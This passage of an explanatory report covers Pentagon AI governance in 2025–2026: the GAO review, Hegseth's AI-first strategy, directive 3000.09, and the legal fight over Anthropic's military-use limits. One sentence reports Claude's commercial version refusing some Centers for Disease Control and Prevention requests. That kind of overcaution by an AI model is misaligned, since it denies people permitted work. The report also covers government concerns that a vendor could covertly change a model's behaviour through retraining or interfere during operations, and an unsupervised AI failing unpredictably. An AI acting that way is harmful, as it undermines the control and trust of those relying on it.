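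The review's strongest findings are those about the council and the vacant posts, because they do not depend on the sample. They also fit the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance, which concluded in November 2024 that the office still needed to act to ensure effective oversight of AI. GAO's survey of projects ended in August 2025, so it cannot show how Hegseth's later orders affected the projects.

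GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. The Pentagon had only partly agreed with one of these, to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and as of September 2025 it had not updated GAO on that work.

The Pentagon agreed by email to both new recommendations in the 2026 review. It had not carried out either by October 22, and it did not answer when NPR asked when it would. Writing a charter should be easy, but Pentagon officials had told GAO that they did not expect to fill the seven posts, so filling them is a better test of whether the Pentagon meant its reply.

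### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed three memos on AI, data and innovation, and promoted them in a speech three days later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. The department began seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One would use AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

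The strategy sets a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This could conflict with directive 3000.09 if a weapon relied on such a model, though not if the model only drafted emails. Thirty days is very little time for the additional testing the directive requires when developers change a weapon's software, or for the new senior review it requires when the change takes the weapon outside what officials approved.

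Hegseth also listed testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, among the possible "blockers" to fast experimentation. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The AI office must track how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The strategy does not require separate tracking of errors or harm to civilians.

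The passage on responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and calls for models without company usage policies that limit lawful military applications. This demand soon led to a dispute over contract limits. The passage does not repeal or mention the five principles or six tenets, but it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Officials who must choose between meeting a tenet and meeting a 30-day deadline can easily tell that the secretary will ask about the deadline.

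The reorganization gives one official several conflicting jobs. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has supervised the AI office since August 2025 and also oversees DARPA. He runs the Barrier Removal Board and is one of three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. He is responsible for speeding up AI, removing rules that slow it down, and helping decide whether some of the riskiest projects should start.

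### The present status of directive 3000.09

The 2023 directive still seems to have been in force in mid-2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Since late 2023, a law has required the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so lawmakers should learn of any change even if the public does not.

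The Barrier Removal Board might weaken the directive without rewriting it. No statute requires senior review, so the board could claim the power to waive it. But the strategy does not mention the directive, under which only the deputy secretary can waive the review. The board could not waive the law of war in any case. The Pentagon could settle the question by stating publicly whether the board may waive reviews of autonomous weapons.

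### Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for offensive and defensive drone programs who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Each service would set up its own branch of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

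The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin limited operations by October 1. Vincent, who obtained the memo for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), notes that such a command needs Congress's authorization. According to the memo, if legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This might let the Pentagon build much of the organization before Congress decides whether to authorize it.

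The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command, as it does to every combatant command. But the directive makes the services, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing and testing weapons. If the new command develops its own weapons, officials should add it to that list, so that it is clear who is responsible for a failed test.

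The command could improve safety by putting people who understand autonomous weapons in charge of them. Scattered drone programs may repeat one another's mistakes, as the Air Force's trouble with the lapsed council suggests. But a commander whose success depends on fielding many drones quickly will have a strong reason to treat each review as a delay.

### The case for speed and the critics' answer

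Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. That reading fits a strategy about AI. He could also mean agreement among Pentagon offices, since in his January speech he made the same claim after complaining about staffing and committee cycles that last months or years.

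The argument for faster approval is that AI models improve so quickly that a system may be out of date by the time a slow bureaucracy approves it, and an enemy with a better one could kill American troops. Old methods also make mistakes, and delaying a more accurate tool prolongs them. Michael has said that the department has historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Hegseth also expects small teams to learn faster by giving tools to troops, collecting their comments within days and fixing the faults.

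Critics answer that an unreliable weapon also endangers the side that uses it. AI researchers and international organizations have warned that weapons that behave unpredictably, or with little human control, could endanger soldiers and civilians and cause wars to escalate quickly. Learning by trial works well for software that drafts memos, but a weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier could kill people before anyone discovers the fault. Fielding a system quickly can also slow its adoption if it fails early and troops stop trusting it. The 2022 plan promoted responsible AI partly as a way to speed adoption.

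Hegseth is more persuasive than the critics about office work but less persuasive about weapons. His strategy generally favors speed in both, while directive 3000.09 reserves its heaviest review for a small class of weapons. That review is unlikely to have caused the Pentagon's slowness, since there is little sign that anyone has used it, although the vague process before 2023 may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons at all.

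The Pentagon's AI office must already measure how long the seven projects take. It could find out what causes the delays by separating the days spent waiting for safety tests from those spent waiting for contracts, security approvals and new staff. It would also need to count the faults the tests catch, because a month's delay is worthwhile if it stops a weapon from firing on the wrong people.

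## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use

In the 1960s ARPA paid for much of American AI research and could influence the field by choosing which projects to fund. The Pentagon now buys its most capable AI models from companies that developed them mostly with private money. In 2025 it awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The four agreements together came to less than 1 percent of that.

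A purchase contract determines what the buyer may do with an existing product, unlike a grant, which affects which questions scientists study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to rule out two military uses. After the company refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

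Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, a safeguard gives each request a risk score, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company therefore depended on the Pentagon to keep its word, much as the university in the fatigue headset example would depend on the Air Force.

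In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon grew more suspicious that winter after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. News reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office, wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether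 Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

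Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

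The Pentagon's power over Anthropic came mainly from its effect on the company's other business. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic told the court that the restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense.

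### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the government's announcements, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon (Associated Press, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. A few days later, it said the Pentagon had agreed to stronger wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

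These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published on weapons was narrower. It barred the software from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it mostly commits the Pentagon to follow its own rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

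OpenAI may have been better able to enforce the terms it did secure. It said it would run the models on cloud servers, keep control of its safety software, and involve employees with security clearances. Anthropic only handed over a model and could not monitor how the military used it. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a vendor might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement is not obviously less risky.

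In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed a competitor's safety arrangements as "safety theater". He wrote it hours after his own company had lost its place at the Pentagon, so he was not a neutral judge.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in Lin's court in California. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires companies to bring challenges in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

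On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as Fortune (2026) reported. She said she was not deciding the policy debate over military AI. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, on three main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a concern about its supply chain.
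- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before it acted. Lin thought a response would have mattered, because Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped arguing otherwise.
- **The limits of the law.** Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to order a boycott by companies whose dealings with Anthropic had no connection to the military. She also found signs that officials had invented their reasons afterward. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

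Lin sided with the government on one significant point, holding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

Lin's ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and the boycott, and she granted a permanent injunction barring agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She also found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury, had acted unlawfully in dropping Claude, MeriTalk reported. The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for defending its limits in public, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept those limits. The Pentagon may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, buy from someone else, and demand "all lawful uses" from every supplier.

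### The appeals court disagrees

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The court said it did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

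| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it denies its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic criticized it in public | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Permissible because of urgency, and any error was harmless |
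| Result | Designation and boycott struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The main legal question was what "manipulate" means. Katsas gave the word a neutral dictionary sense, to arrange or control something skillfully. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but it shaped each new version's behavior through training. Katsas thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions forever.

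Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" to cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress had meant the law to apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

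CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her, arguing that the ruling turns a defense against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the concern is reasonable. Many software companies restrict how customers use their products, and under this ruling a defense secretary could treat an openly stated restriction as a security risk.

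The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and a defense contractor may buy it for unrelated business. But the courts disagree on the factual question of whether the Pentagon acted because of what Anthropic said or because of what it would not sign.

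Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's March order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August decision was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He noted that it had reversed three major rulings that favored the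 executive branch since 2018.

### The government's case

One view is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a computer program, within limits set by law, and that the company supplying it should have no more say than a truck manufacturer has over where the military drives its trucks. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can remove the head of a software company.

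The government also worried about delay, because a commander facing a swarm of incoming drones could not wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position. He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

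Government lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. A company could train its own moral judgments into a new version without telling the customer. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. Claude's refusals had already caused problems for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version declined some requests until Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency on a solution.

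The argument about democratic control is strong, but it justifies choosing another supplier better than it justifies a boycott. The argument about opacity is weak in another way, because it applies to every leading model. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, while other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newer model, for cybersecurity.

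### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knew how Claude fails. Language models make mistakes that their developers do not expect, and the risk grows when the models act without supervision. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It did not claim a right to approve military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

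Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mainly about gaps in the law, where a promise to obey the law offers little protection. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. People had some protection when analysts had to read such records themselves, but AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Congress feared something close to this when it ended Total Information Awareness in 2003.

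The Pentagon has its own testers, and directive 3000.09 already requires them to assess autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. If Claude passed their tests, Anthropic's argument about reliability would be weaker, though the company might know about failures the testers had missed. Its objection to surveillance does not depend on how well Claude works, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier.

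Company promises are less durable than laws. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons less than seven years after making it, and Anthropic could change its terms too. Its limits never applied to OpenAI or any other supplier. People who distrust Hegseth's judgment may be glad Anthropic refused, but they might object if a company they distrusted refused to allow a military use they considered necessary.

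The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who has the final say in future cases, which helps explain why neither side would accept a seemingly small compromise.

### Researchers and the public

The court files contain some evidence of what AI professionals thought. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at major companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington, in a personal capacity, even though their employers competed with it for Pentagon work. Anthropic's supporters were defending a company that wanted to keep most of its military business, whereas Google's employees in 2018 had wanted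 their company to leave Project Maven.

The briefs do not show whether fewer researchers are now willing to do defense work. People who sign a legal brief feel more strongly than most, and 38 people are a tiny share of the profession. The dispute could also make researchers either less or more willing to do this work. Someone who would build software for intelligence analysts but not for autonomous weapons might avoid the Pentagon if suppliers can no longer rule out use in weapons. The work might become more attractive to researchers who think companies should not overrule elected officials.

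Other supporters of Anthropic included former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, also backed the company, so support was not confined to people who dislike the military. This list does not measure public opinion, however, and many of these supporters may have cared less about the two limits than about free speech or the treatment of contractors. Someone could believe that the Pentagon should decide how to use AI and still object to it punishing a company for disagreeing.

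### Leaving it to Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued in Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than Hegseth or Amodei. A statute would apply to every supplier, not just those that signed a particular contract. Congress could also hold hearings, receive classified evidence and change the rules as the technology improved. The Pentagon negotiated the terms of its AI contracts in private, and the public learned about its talks with Anthropic mainly because they failed.

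In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which covers both of Anthropic's limits. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and its use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. These restrictions would apply to the Pentagon itself, so they would remain in force if the military changed suppliers.

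Such a law would give "all lawful uses" a clearer meaning, and Anthropic might then have less reason to insist on its own terms. But a company could still believe that its model was too unreliable for a use Congress allowed. A defense secretary could still treat that company's refusal as a supply-chain risk, unless Congress also amended the 2018 law or the D.C. Circuit changed its reading of it.
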